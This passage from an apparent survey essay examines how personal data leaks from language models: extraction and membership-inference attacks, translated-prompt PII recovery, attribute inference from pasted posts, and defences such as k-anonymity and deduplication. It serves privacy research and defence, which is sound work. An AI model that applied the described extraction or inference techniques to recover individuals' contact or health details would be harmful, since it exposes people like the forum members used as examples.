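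The researchers then fine-tuned models to fill in masked words and counted how many of each patient's unique words a model predicted. They used this count to decide whose records had been in the training data. For the largest model, the test detected 31% of the patients at a 1% false positive rate. It detected 27% when the researchers had replaced names and other direct identifiers with an "X" before training. For a smaller model, BERT, the replacement raised the figure from 11% to 15%.

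These results do not show that an outsider could name the patients. The test assumed someone who already had the training records, as a hospital checking its own model would. A word can also be unique in a small collection without identifying anyone outside it. Boutet and colleagues give the example of "vertebra", which might appear in only one patient's data. To complete a linkage attack, an outsider would need the model to produce several such details together and another source that connected them to a name.

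### Recognising a right answer

If an attacker searches the forum's table for a nurse born in 1979 and no row matches, the attacker learns that the table contains no such person. A language model asked for the number of someone who never posted may still produce a plausible one. Developers can train a chatbot to decline such requests, but a refusal does not show whether the number is in the weights.

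Linkage attacks on messy data can also match the wrong person. They limit these errors by giving no answer when a match is doubtful, as the Netflix algorithm did. Lermen and colleagues' web-search agent gave no name for 86 of the 338 Hacker News users. In the closed tests, the attacker could also compare every account in a fixed pool.

An extraction attacker has to generate candidates before choosing among them. In Lukas and colleagues' reconstruction attack on the Enron emails, the attacker chose the right name about 70% of the time when the model had generated it as a candidate. But the right name was often missing from the candidates, so the overall success rate was no higher than about 15%, even for the largest model.

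Collecting more output adds wrong answers as well as right ones. When the same researchers sampled text from a model fine-tuned on court cases, about half of the personal details in the first 500,000 tokens were real. By 4 million tokens they had found more real details, but the share that were real had fallen to 30%. They could check each detail against the training text, which an outside attacker usually cannot do.

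*ProPILE* measures risk partly by the number of queries needed. If a model produces Mara's phone number once in 100 attempts on average, 100 attempts will produce it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mara would recognise it, so this is a sensible test for people checking their own details. A stranger might have to call dozens of different numbers to find hers, unless it came up noticeably more often than the rest.

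### Rare people and repeated strings

A person in a table is easier to re-identify when few others share the same combination of facts, while a string is easier to extract from a language model the more often it occurs in the training text. Both can be true of the same information, since a detail that belongs to only one person can still be repeated. Mara's number, for example, is hers alone but appears in three posts.

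The hospital records show the same pattern. A word found in only one patient's records may still occur there many times. Some identifiers appeared up to 200 times in the training data, and the models predicted the most repeated ones most often.

The difference affects which protections work. Suppose another nurse born in 1987 moves to district 402 and joins the forum. Two rows now fit Mara's description, so the attacker's chance of picking hers falls from 100% to 50%. But the newcomer does little to protect Mara's phone number if the attacker prompts the model with the exact words that precede it. The prompt would fit both women only if it were limited to occupation, birth year and district.

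Deleting two of Mara's three posts, by contrast, would probably make her number harder to extract, but it would not change her row in the table if the remaining post still mentioned her migraine treatment.

### A broader description of both attacks

A defender of the explanatory claim can give up the talk of rows and matches. On this view, both attacks are inference about one person from a release and outside knowledge. Let F be the facts the attacker already has, R the release and y the unknown detail. The release helps the attacker if

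Pr(y | F, R) > Pr(y | F).

The model raised the probability of guessing the last four digits of Mara's number from 0.0001 to about 0.66, and the table turned a guess about her migraine treatment into a certainty. The formula also covers attacks that start with no facts about anyone, since F can be empty, and R does not need to have rows.

Kulynych and colleagues support this view mathematically. They measure an attack by how far its success exceeds the baseline, and prove a single bound for differentially private algorithms that covers re-identification, attribute inference and data reconstruction.

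The broader description explains why both kinds of attack need a baseline and why whether a release is dangerous can depend on who has it.

But the description also covers attacks other than these two. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from clues scattered across their messages. A model can do this without having seen the person's data in training, by applying general knowledge of dialects, prices and place names to the text in its prompt. In that case the weights still help the attacker, so the inequality holds, but the attacker has extracted nothing about that person from them.

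Kulynych and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an attacker who already knows every record except one. Such an attacker learns nothing new from general patterns in the other records, so any gain must come from the missing record. This assumption is sensible for proving a guarantee, but a stranger typing questions into a chatbot knows far less.

The description also leaves out how the two attacks work. A bound on success limits what an attacker can achieve, but it does not explain why repeated strings are easier to extract or why a tuned prompt finds more phone numbers. The forum's operator could not learn from the inequality that coarser birth years would help against linkage and that deleting duplicate posts would help against extraction.

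## Telling a remembered detail from a guessed one

Many employers build email addresses from a first name, a dot, a surname and the company's domain. A model that has learned this convention can produce the right address for someone who appears nowhere in its training text, or a well-formed address that belongs to nobody. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore separates output that only looks like personal data from details that also appear in the training corpus. That check catches invented addresses, but an address that passes it could still be a well-informed guess rather than a memorised one.

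Whether a detail was remembered or guessed affects the comparison with linkage, because a model that guesses by applying a naming convention reveals nothing from the person's own posts. Deleting those posts before training would not have changed its answer.

### Training with and without the text

The most direct test is to train the model again without the person's text and see whether it still gives the detail. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, call the difference counterfactual memorisation:

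mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here x is a training document, S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. E is the average over many subsets and training runs.

Suppose Mara's surname is Holm and her work email follows her clinic's usual pattern. A model trained on text containing the address might give it a probability of 0.60, and a model trained without that text might give it 0.55. The difference is only 0.05 because the model can mostly guess the address from the pattern. For the last four digits of her phone number, the probabilities were 0.66 and 0.0001, so nearly all of the model's success came from training on her posts.

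Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. They used the share of correctly predicted tokens as M. A news item in capital letters scored 0.65. A notice about stock options, written from a template, scored 0.04 because the models could learn its wording from other notices.

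A low score does not always mean a detail is safe. Mara's number appears in three posts, so a model trained without one of them can still learn it from the other two. To find out whether the number came from the training data, researchers would have to leave every text that contains it out of training, including anything her cousin posted.

The test is also expensive. The models tested had only about 112 million weights each, and nobody is likely to train hundreds of copies of a commercial model to check one person's details. Regulators, however, have their own with-and-without test.

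Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used an approach that takes less computation. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights. Both models in a pair learned from the same web text, but one also received extra material, including artificial biographies. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. A model's accuracy on the biographies that appeared zero times shows how well it can guess.

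### Deciding whether a text was in the training data

Outsiders who cannot retrain a company's model can try membership inference. The attack gives each text a score, such as the model's average loss on it. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

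*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models, some of which were trained on that text. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, but under realistic training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. For their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, it was 0.553.

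Newer attacks have not done much better. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tested 18 of them on open models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best reached 0.68. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites Duan and colleagues' explanation that a large model trains on most texts only about once, and that near-copies make it harder to distinguish texts in the training data from texts outside it. Repetition makes the task much easier. On the biographies in Wei and colleagues' largest model, the best attack had an AUC of 0.57 for one copy, 0.69 for four, 0.90 for 16 and 1.00 for 64.

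Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. An attack could separate the two groups by subject matter, without any evidence of which texts the model was trained on. *OLMo-Detect* found that mismatched groups could shift an attack's AUC by as much as 0.42. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this problem by using matched groups, but it requires the training data, copies of the model saved during training, and the exact order of the training examples. Outsiders rarely have any of these for a commercial model.

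Testing a whole dataset is easier than testing one text, because many weak signals add up. A forum's operator might therefore be able to show that a developer trained on the forum, even if Mara could not show it for her own post.

Hayes and colleagues also found that success at membership inference was a poor guide to extraction. Of the 1,000 texts their attack flagged most strongly, 713 were training texts. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

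### How much the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier studies mistook a lot of guessing for memorisation. They measure how much of a detail is already in the prompt:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here, s is the detail, p is the prompt, |s| is the length of the detail, and LCS is the length of the longest run of consecutive characters that s and p share. The researchers first convert the text to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain without its ending, then average the two, weighted by length.

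Suppose a prompt contains only the name Mara Holm, and her address is mara.holm@forum.example. All eight letters before the @ sign are in the prompt, so that part scores 1. The longest match between "forum" and the prompt is one letter out of five, so "forum" scores 0.2. The overall overlap is (8 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) / 13, or about 0.69.

The study covered 32 languages and three multilingual mGPT models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights, all trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. When the researchers gave the largest model the 100 tokens before each detail, it correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for correct email addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18.

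When the overlap was below 0.5, the models recovered almost nothing in any language. Half of the largest model's correct phone numbers came from French text, which had many near-identical numbers. In many successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed only at the end.

The best evidence for guessing comes from 16,826 passages with email addresses that were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the largest model recovered these addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. If memorisation had contributed much to the results, the model should have recovered the training addresses more often.

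An average can still hide a few memorised details. The largest model completed one Belarusian email address that had no overlap with the prompt and one English phone number with an overlap of only 0.20. A model is very unlikely to guess most of a phone number correctly unless the number follows some pattern that the overlap score misses.

Overlap is also an imperfect measure of how easy a detail is to guess. If a prompt contains the first six digits of Mara's ten-digit phone number, the overlap is at least 0.6, but a blind guess at the last four has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so a correct answer would be strong evidence of memorisation. This problem affects few of the study's phone numbers, since an average overlap of 0.85 usually leaves only one or two digits to guess.

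Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. Only about 0.3% of the details the largest model produced were real. Eight membership inference attacks on passages containing email addresses had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

### Whether extra facts help

Luo and colleagues also tested association. They asked for each email address using three styles of prompt, first with only the person's name and then with the name and phone number. This is a direct test of the linkage comparison, because in a table a second correct fact can narrow the search but can never make the right row stop matching. The largest model gave the following numbers of correct email addresses:

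| Style of prompt | Name only | Name and phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 55 | 38 |
| Sentence about the person | 17 | 41 |
| Sentence in the person's voice | 9 | 12 |

The extra fact helped in two prompt styles and hurt in the third. Across all three, the total rose from 81 to 91 for the largest model and from 76 to 111 for the smallest, but fell from 72 to 42 for the middle one. The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the extra fact.

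Guessing explains this result better than lookup does. About 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ sign nearly always resembled the person's name, so a phone number would not help in guessing them. When the researchers asked for phone numbers instead, the largest model got none right from the name alone and 12 right when the prompt also gave the email address. In all 12 cases, the email address contained digits from the phone number.

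Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that a second detail raised exact recovery of email addresses about fivefold. They used a different model and did not control for overlap. But if the models in the mGPT test had memorised almost none of these people's details, that test cannot show whether extra facts would help an attacker recover a memorised one.

Wei and colleagues' experiment is more informative here because they knew which biographies their models had seen repeatedly. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 16 copies of a biography supplied missing details with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt gave most of the biography, but was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the name. The extra facts may have helped, as they do in linkage, but the fuller prompts also repeated more of the biography's original wording, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those facts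 from prefix recall.

The researchers separated the two to some extent by training another model on differently worded versions of each biography. When the biographies were repeated many times, this model recovered details from the name alone more accurately than the model trained on identical copies. This result is relevant to social media, where people often mention the same facts about themselves in different words.

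### Recovering details through translated prompts

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, found far more leakage. They took 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from web pages in the Pile. They prompted seven models with the 200 tokens of English text before each detail, then with translations of that text into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They also used language models to reword the passages. When they checked 200 translated passages for each type of detail, they found no copies online, so the models had probably not seen the translations in training.

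Dividing the published counts by the number of details tested gives the following success rates. Each cell shows the percentage for the original English, the French translation and the reworded English:

| Model | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8 / 2.8 / 0.8 | 3.6 / 1.7 / 0.8 | 5.4 / 1.1 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 / 5.5 / 1.4 | 7.0 / 4.2 / 1.7 | 12.9 / 3.7 / 1.1 |
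| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.2 / 4.4 / 1.6 | 5.2 / 2.9 / 2.2 | 6.6 / 1.2 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.6 / 5.3 / 2.0 | 7.0 / 4.5 / 2.6 | 9.5 / 1.8 / 1.0 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5.6 / 2.5 / 1.6 | 5.7 / 0.9 / 1.8 | 4.6 / 0.1 / 0.3 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 7.7 / 2.6 / 2.1 | 9.4 / 1.5 / 2.7 | 8.5 / 0.1 / 0.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3 / 4.7 / 3.2 | 15.5 / 2.6 / 4.8 | 16.5 / 0.6 / 1.7 |

In the paper's tests with the original English prompts, most of the models completed a larger share of the phone numbers than of the Twitter handles. The paper describes handles as leaking at far higher rates than email addresses or phone numbers, which is true of the raw counts, but the researchers tested many more handles. GPT-Neo and GPT-J trained on the Pile, while the developers of Llama and Qwen have not confirmed that their models did.

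Nazare and colleagues did not control for cues. They did not measure overlap or test details the models had never seen, and they told the rewording models to keep names and handles unchanged. A handle based on someone's name is as easy to guess from a French passage as from an English one. The results are partly consistent with such guessing. Translated prompts recovered up to 91% as many handles as the English originals, but at most 69% as many email addresses and 29% as many phone numbers.

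Guessing cannot easily explain GPT-J's phone numbers, though. The model correctly completed 495 of them from the original English but only 18 from the French translations. If it had been copying digits from earlier in the passage, it should have been able to copy them from the translation too. It still wrote a phone number in 1,547 of the French completions, but nearly all were wrong. Some of the French completions may have failed only because the number format changed, but most of the 495 successes probably depended on the original wording, as one would expect from prefix recall.

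The effect of rewording is harder to interpret. GPT-J's success rate on handles fell from 11.3% to 3.2% after rewording, even though the names remained in the prompt, which suggests that the model was not relying on names alone. But a reworded passage may no longer end where a handle would naturally come next. The Italian and Spanish rewordings also often changed the meaning, scoring 41 to 54 out of 100 for shared meaning with the original, compared with about 84 for the English ones.

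### An experiment to settle the disagreement

The choice of model cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because both tested GPT-J. Luo and colleagues found that it completed 0.95% of the addresses in the Enron emails, while Nazare and colleagues found that it completed 15.5% of those on web pages. This may be because a website can print the same contact details on every page, which would make them easier to memorise. Prompt length may also matter, since the mGPT tests used 100 tokens and Nazare and colleagues used 200. The mGPT models also had to learn dozens of languages, and Luo and colleagues did not test Twitter handles.

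An easy first step would be to repeat the web-page test on the Pile's test set, which GPT-J should not have been trained on. Researchers could then compare details from the training and test sets that have the same overlap. If GPT-J did equally well on both, it would be guessing.

A more conclusive experiment would use pairs of models like those of Wei and colleagues. Researchers would write posts by invented people whose contact details were unrelated to their names, and train only one model in each pair on the posts. They would then prompt both models with the original wording, a translation, the name alone, and the name with other facts. If the model trained on the posts produced the contact details more accurately, the difference would be due to memorisation.

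Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, did something similar with invented patient records. They added 100 records to 5,000 ordinary ones, and each added record contained a newly coined drug name that a model could not have learned elsewhere. They had to use the not-yet-fine-tuned model as a reference because some groups of drug names were harder to predict than others from the start.

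Both teams are probably partly right. Models may mostly guess the details of people who appear once in a huge corpus, while memorising details that appear many times. Wei and colleagues' results for one copy and 64 copies suggest this.

### Inferring facts from posts in the prompt

A model can also infer facts about someone from posts that an attacker pastes into the prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2024) studied this using real Reddit comments. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues created *SynthPAI*, a dataset of more than 7,800 comments by 300 invented people, so that later research could avoid exposing real people. GPT-4 inferred attributes such as age, sex, income and location with about 78% accuracy on both datasets, judged against human labels.

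Accuracy fell only slightly when the comments were first run through anonymisation software. In one example, the software removed the word "Tokyo" from an invented person's comments but left remarks about game development and temples. The model still inferred that the writer was a game developer in Tokyo.

Posts supplied in the prompt can be newer than the model, in which case their counterfactual memorisation is zero. Leaving Mara's posts out of the training data would not stop someone from pasting them into a chatbot and asking where she lives. That person could then use the answer as auxiliary information in a linkage attack.

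### When a correct guess does harm

If a model gives a stranger Mara's correct work email, the stranger can write to her whether the model memorised the address or guessed it. But anyone who knows her clinic's naming convention could have worked out the address, so the model has added little. A correct guess about her migraine treatment could do more damage, because an employer might act on it without asking her, and she could not change her medical history as she could an email address.

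Contact details are also easy to check. An attacker with ten possible addresses for Mara can write to all of them, so a model can be useful even if most of its guesses are wrong. The wrong guesses may affect other people, like the man who received calls meant for clinics and pharmacies. Guesses about someone's health are harder to check, so people are more likely to believe a false one.

The difference between memorising and guessing matters most to Mara when she wants the model to stop giving out her personal details. Retraining the model without her posts would keep it from reciting her phone number, but it could still guess her work email.

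## Applying k-anonymity to training text, weights and outputs

Leaving Mara's posts out of the training data stops a model from memorising them, but also from learning anything else from them. A milder protection, based on the transfer claim, would be to keep the data and hide each person in a group of at least k. A developer could try this on the training data, the weights, or the model's output.

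### Training on a k-anonymous table

The claim is easiest to defend for tables. Suppose the forum's operator trains a model to predict members' treatments, using only the 3-anonymous version of the table. Anyone with that version could run the same training program, so no attack on the model's weights can reveal anything about the members that the 3-anonymous table would not.

In *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (2020), Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues at IBM measured how much this reduces accuracy. Earlier models trained on anonymised tables had often been inaccurate, because the anonymisation software grouped records without regard to what the model had to predict. The IBM researchers instead trained a model on the original records, then trained a decision tree to imitate its predictions and used the tree to group the records. A decision tree sorts records with a series of questions,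 such as whether someone works more than 40 hours a week, until each record reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every leaf had to hold at least k records. They gave all the records in a leaf the quasi-identifier values of one real record from that leaf, then retrained the model on the result.

They then ran a membership inference attack on the models. Half of the records in the test came from the training data, so a blind guess would be right 50% of the time:

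| Data and model | k | Model accuracy, before / after | Attack accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, random forest | 100 | 83% / 81% | 58% / 50% |
| Census incomes, neural network | 50 | 89% / 81% | 53% / 50% |
| Loans, random forest | 100 | 92% / 92% | 67% / 51% |
| Loans, neural network | 200 | 95% / 92% | 54% / 50% |

The random forests, which combine many decision trees, provide better evidence than the neural networks. The attack on the neural networks was barely better than guessing even without anonymisation, so anonymisation had little to prevent.

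Two details weaken the guarantee. In the experiments, the researchers built the tree from one part of the data and anonymised another, so the minimum leaf size did not by itself ensure k matching records in the anonymised part. Each group also takes its values from a real person, so an attacker who knows that only one person has those values can infer that this person was in the data.

The method also requires structured data in which people resemble one another. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, the original model was 66% accurate, but Goldsteen and colleagues could not get above 24% after anonymisation, even with k = 2.

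A model trained on a k-anonymous table also has the table's weaknesses. If all three members of Mara's class had the same treatment, the model would learn to predict that treatment for anyone who fits the description. *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) reports that some people in each of its three datasets were still at risk from this homogeneity attack at k = 5. Composition is also a risk, since two models trained on overlapping tables could reveal as much as the two tables.

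### Why text resists

A forum post has no columns for its publisher to sort into identifying and harmless ones. Treating every word in the language as a column, and recording whether each member has used it, would produce a table even sparser than Netflix's. Making its rows match would mean deleting most of what people wrote.

*Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary words can identify a person even when names are masked. The researchers trained neural networks to match the opening of a Wikipedia biography with the right person's fact box, out of 728,321. The networks matched 99.6% of the original texts, 79.7% after software had masked all the names of people, organisations and places, and 31.9% after the researchers had masked every word that also appeared in the fact box. A simpler program that searched for shared words matched 4.3% and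 0% of the two masked versions, so a publisher who checked only with that program would have thought the texts were safe.

One method masks words one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal most reduces a model's confidence in the right person. It stops when the model ranks at least K other people above that person. With a strict enough setting, none of the test models could identify anyone in 1,000 documents, but the method had masked 43.5% of the words. Masking the rarest words first required removing 82.2% to get the same result.

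The K in this method provides a weaker guarantee than the k in k-anonymity, because it means only that a particular model ranks K people above the right person, not that the masked biography fits K people equally well. When Morris and colleagues compared two of their own models on the same masked texts, the models often ranked the right person very differently.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested tools that companies use to clean text before training a language model on it or sending it to one. They had GPT-4.1 write medical, business and chatbot conversations based on profiles from US census data. Each conversation contained one direct identifier and five other details, such as a birth date, state or occupation. After a tool cleaned the text, GPT-4.1 tried to infer what was missing. An attack succeeded if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if its correct guesses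 gave it more than a one in five chance of picking the right person out of the US population. The second condition corresponds to k = 5.

On average, the attack re-identified 44% of people when the text stated the details plainly and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms, such as slang or partly masked numbers. When the text only hinted at the five details and included no direct identifier, the rate was 28%, only slightly below the 32% without cleaning. Text cleaned with Microsoft's Azure tool had the lowest overall rate, but the tool also removed a lot of harmless text. These rates are not typical of people who write online, because the researchers chose people whose five details made them easy to identify.

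Anonymization can be much less effective when the list of quasi-identifiers is incomplete. In one study, a language model repeatedly rewrote text and checked it against a simulated attacker. For plainly stated details, re-identification fell to 2% when the model had a list of all 15 attributes that might appear, but the rate was 44% when the list had only five of them. The publishers of the EdX data had a similar problem because they had not counted course certificates as quasi-identifiers.

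Cleaning posts one at a time can also leave a person identifiable. Mara might mention her job as a nurse in one post, her birth year in a second and her district in a third. Each detail fits three of the forum's six members, so a tool that requires k = 3 for each post would leave all three details in place. Only Mara fits all three, so anyone who reads the posts under the same username can still single her out.

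### Estimating how many people fit a post

Someone writing a post cannot count matching rows in a table, but can estimate how many people in the world fit the description. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, had language models do this with the formula

k = n · P(X₁, …, Xⱼ),

where n is the size of the population and the second term is the share of people who have all the disclosed attributes X₁ to Xⱼ. The method, called BRANCH, splits this share into a chain of simpler questions. Suppose 9,000 people live in Mara's district, 1.4% of them were born in 1987, and 4% of those are nurses. Then k is 9,000 × 0.014 × 0.04, or about five.

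The language model also has to identify which attributes affect one another. If Mara's post reveals that she is a woman, halving the estimate would be wrong, because most nurses are women. Zheng and colleagues found that models often made this kind of mistake without BRANCH, for example by treating autism and social anxiety as unrelated.

BRANCH's estimates of k came within a factor of five of the reference value about 73% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn someone that a post fits a handful of people rather than a million, but for a true k of 5, any estimate from 1 to 25 would count as correct. Human annotators estimated the reference values, and they were off by 22% on average when they used the same procedure on groups of known size.

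Zheng and colleagues explain that an estimate of k = 1 means someone who already knows the disclosed facts, such as a friend who recognises an event in the post, could identify the writer. It does not mean that any stranger could, because few public databases would contain all of those facts.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, used a version of BRANCH that needs less computation to help a small local model rewrite people's questions before sending them to a remote chatbot. They tuned the local model's instructions to improve the chatbot's answers and raise the estimated k. The estimates hardly changed, possibly because the estimator assumed a population of 400 million when it lacked the information for an estimate. A highly unusual detail with no published statistics could therefore look safe. Four of the six local models also leaked more explicit PII after tuning,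 which did not penalise such leaks. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate their estimates against real population data.

Another approach measures how far a particular attacker can narrow the candidates. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026), the auditor runs an attack on documents whose subjects are known. For each document x, the attack assigns a probability p to every candidate, and the auditor gives each candidate y the score

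s(x, y) = Σ p(y′ | x), summed over all candidates y′ at least as probable as y.

The score is low for candidates near the top of the attacker's list. With 99 practice documents and a confidence level of 95%, the auditor takes the right person's score for each document and uses the 95th lowest as a threshold. For a new document, every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold goes on a shortlist. If the new document comes from the same source as the practice ones, the shortlist contains the right person with at least 95% probability.

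The researchers compare the shortlist to the group that hides a person in a k-anonymous table, but the shortlist's size depends on what the attacker knows. In a test on court records with the quasi-identifiers removed, there were 1,268 candidates. When the attacker knew only basic case information, the median shortlist included all of them. With keywords from each case, the median fell to four, and with the case text it fell to one. The 95% figure also fails if the attacker differs from the one used to set the threshold. In a test on blogs, the auditor set the threshold for an attacker with ten known posts per author. When the attacker had only one, the shortlist included the right author 83.5% of the time.

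These audits can help a forum's operator decide which posts to withhold from training. But they don't show that k people share everything an attacker might find in the posts, so they don't guarantee k-anonymity for the posts or for a model trained on them.

### No groups of records in the weights

Checking k-anonymity means taking a row t, looking up its quasi-identifier values t[Q], and counting the rows in its equivalence class E(t). A file of weights has no records that could serve as t, because each training example affects many weights that also depend on many other examples. It also has no columns for birth year or district, so one cannot look up which other people have the same values as Mara.

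Treating the whole weights file as a single row does not help, because the row would be unique, and publishing five copies would make it 5-anonymous without protecting anyone. Generalising a table, for example by rounding birth years, makes a person look like other people. Rounding the weights also replaces precise values with coarser ones, but it only makes a weight look like other weights.

Varshney and Torra (2024), in *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models*, use a definition that counts training sets instead of rows. A model satisfies it if at least k possible training sets would have produced the same model, or one within a small distance Δ of it, and no record belongs to all of those sets. An attacker who has the model then cannot tell which set its developer used. To find such models, they divide the data into separate samples, train a network on each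 from the same starting weights, group the networks that end up close together, and release the average of a large group.

This is a coherent version of k-anonymity for models, but Varshney and Torra tested it only on networks with 10 to 40 hidden neurons. They note that training rarely produces the same larger network twice, which is why the definition needs the distance Δ. They also prove a lower bound on the chance that k models end up close, but the bound shrinks with every round of training. If the models stay close with 99% probability in each round, the bound after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

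Even a model that meets this definition could output Mara's number. Her three posts are separate records, so three training sets with no records in common could each contain one of them. A model trained on any of these sets could memorize her number, and an attacker who extracted it would not need to know which set the developer had used.

### Counting documents instead of people

Research on model outputs has its own k, which is easy to confuse with the one in k-anonymity. In their study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues call a string s extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. The string is k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and

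|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k,

where X is the set of training examples and s ⊆ x means that example x contains the string. "Eidetic" refers to photographic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once.

In k-anonymity, k is the minimum number of matching records, so a higher k is safer. A lower k is more worrying in k-eidetic memorisation, where k is the maximum number of training examples that contain the string, because a model that reproduces a string from one web page has probably memorised something its developer never meant it to learn. Memorisation at a higher k can still be harmful. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a company whose employees often mention an unreleased product in private.

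What counts as an example also matters. GPT-2's developers treated each web page as one example, so a phone number printed ten times on a single page counts once. Three different quantities are therefore involved: the number of people a string describes, the number of documents that contain it, and the number of copies in the training text. The forum shows how they can diverge:

| String and situation | People | Documents | Copies |
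|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's number, with each post a separate document | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mara's number, with all three posts on one web page | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mara's number, after ten other sites copy one of the posts | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| "Nurse", used once by each of the forum's three nurses | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first and last rows have the same number of documents and copies, but only the last describes a group of people. Someone who learns that a member is a nurse still has three candidates, but posting her number three times does not protect Mara from someone who extracts it from the model. The ten extra copies in the third row would make her less safe, because repetition makes a string easier to extract.

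### Removing duplicate text

Developers can reduce the number of copies by deduplicating the training text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two tools for this. The first finds exact repeats. It joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts the text that starts at each position alphabetically, which puts repeated passages next to each other. When two documents share at least 50 tokens in a row, the tool deletes the shared passage from one of them.

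The second tool looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as advertisements that differ only in the name of a city. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates s, the share of distinct runs that two documents have in common. It flags the pair for closer comparison with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The formula gives a fairly sharp cutoff. A pair with s = 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of being flagged, and a pair with s = 0.6 has less than a 2% chance.

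The web corpus C4 contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times, even though its developers had removed some duplicates. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original corpus and on deduplicated versions. After one pass through the original, 1.9% of the tokens in the model's unprompted output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training text. The figure was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the one trained without exact repeats. Both predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original corpus.

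Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage that occurred ten times in the training text appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. They also generated a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on the original C4 produced about 1.43 million distinct training passages of 400 characters, and the model trained on deduplicated text produced about 68,000.

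Models produce a passage with ten copies in the training text a thousand times as often as a passage with one, so the rate seems to grow with the cube of the number of copies. If that also held for a phone number, deleting two of the three copies of Mara's number would make a model produce it about 27 times less often. But Kandpal and colleagues measured passages of around 100 characters or more, so this figure is at best a rough guide. They also found that doubling the number of passes through the training text roughly tripled the rate, so extra passes can undo some of the benefit of deleting copies.

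These tools would probably not find Mara's number. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, and the three posts may have nothing else in common. In a collection of single news sentences, Lee and colleagues found that 90% of the documents were too short for the exact-match tool to check, even if two were identical. Many social-media posts are just as short. Lowering the threshold to ten tokens would catch more phone numbers, but it would also delete many ordinary phrases.

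Near-copies that escape deduplication can still make a model more likely to memorise a passage. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that planted invented passages in a model's training text and measured memorisation by how well a membership inference attack could detect them. The AUC was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten exact copies. It was 0.87 when the researchers replaced four tokens in each extra copy, and 0.68 when they replaced 32, about a third of the passage. The model still memorised the passage to a significant degree when the researchers spaced the changes so that no two copies shared a run of 50 tokens. The experiment tested detection, not extraction, but it suggests that Mara would gain little if other sites reworded her post slightly before republishing it.

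Deduplication also keeps one copy of everything. If a developer deletes two of the three posts and the model trained on the remaining one still reproduces Mara's number, the number is 1-eidetic memorised. That is the most worrying case by that definition, even though the deletion made reproduction less likely. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to remove sensitive data such as passwords and medical records.

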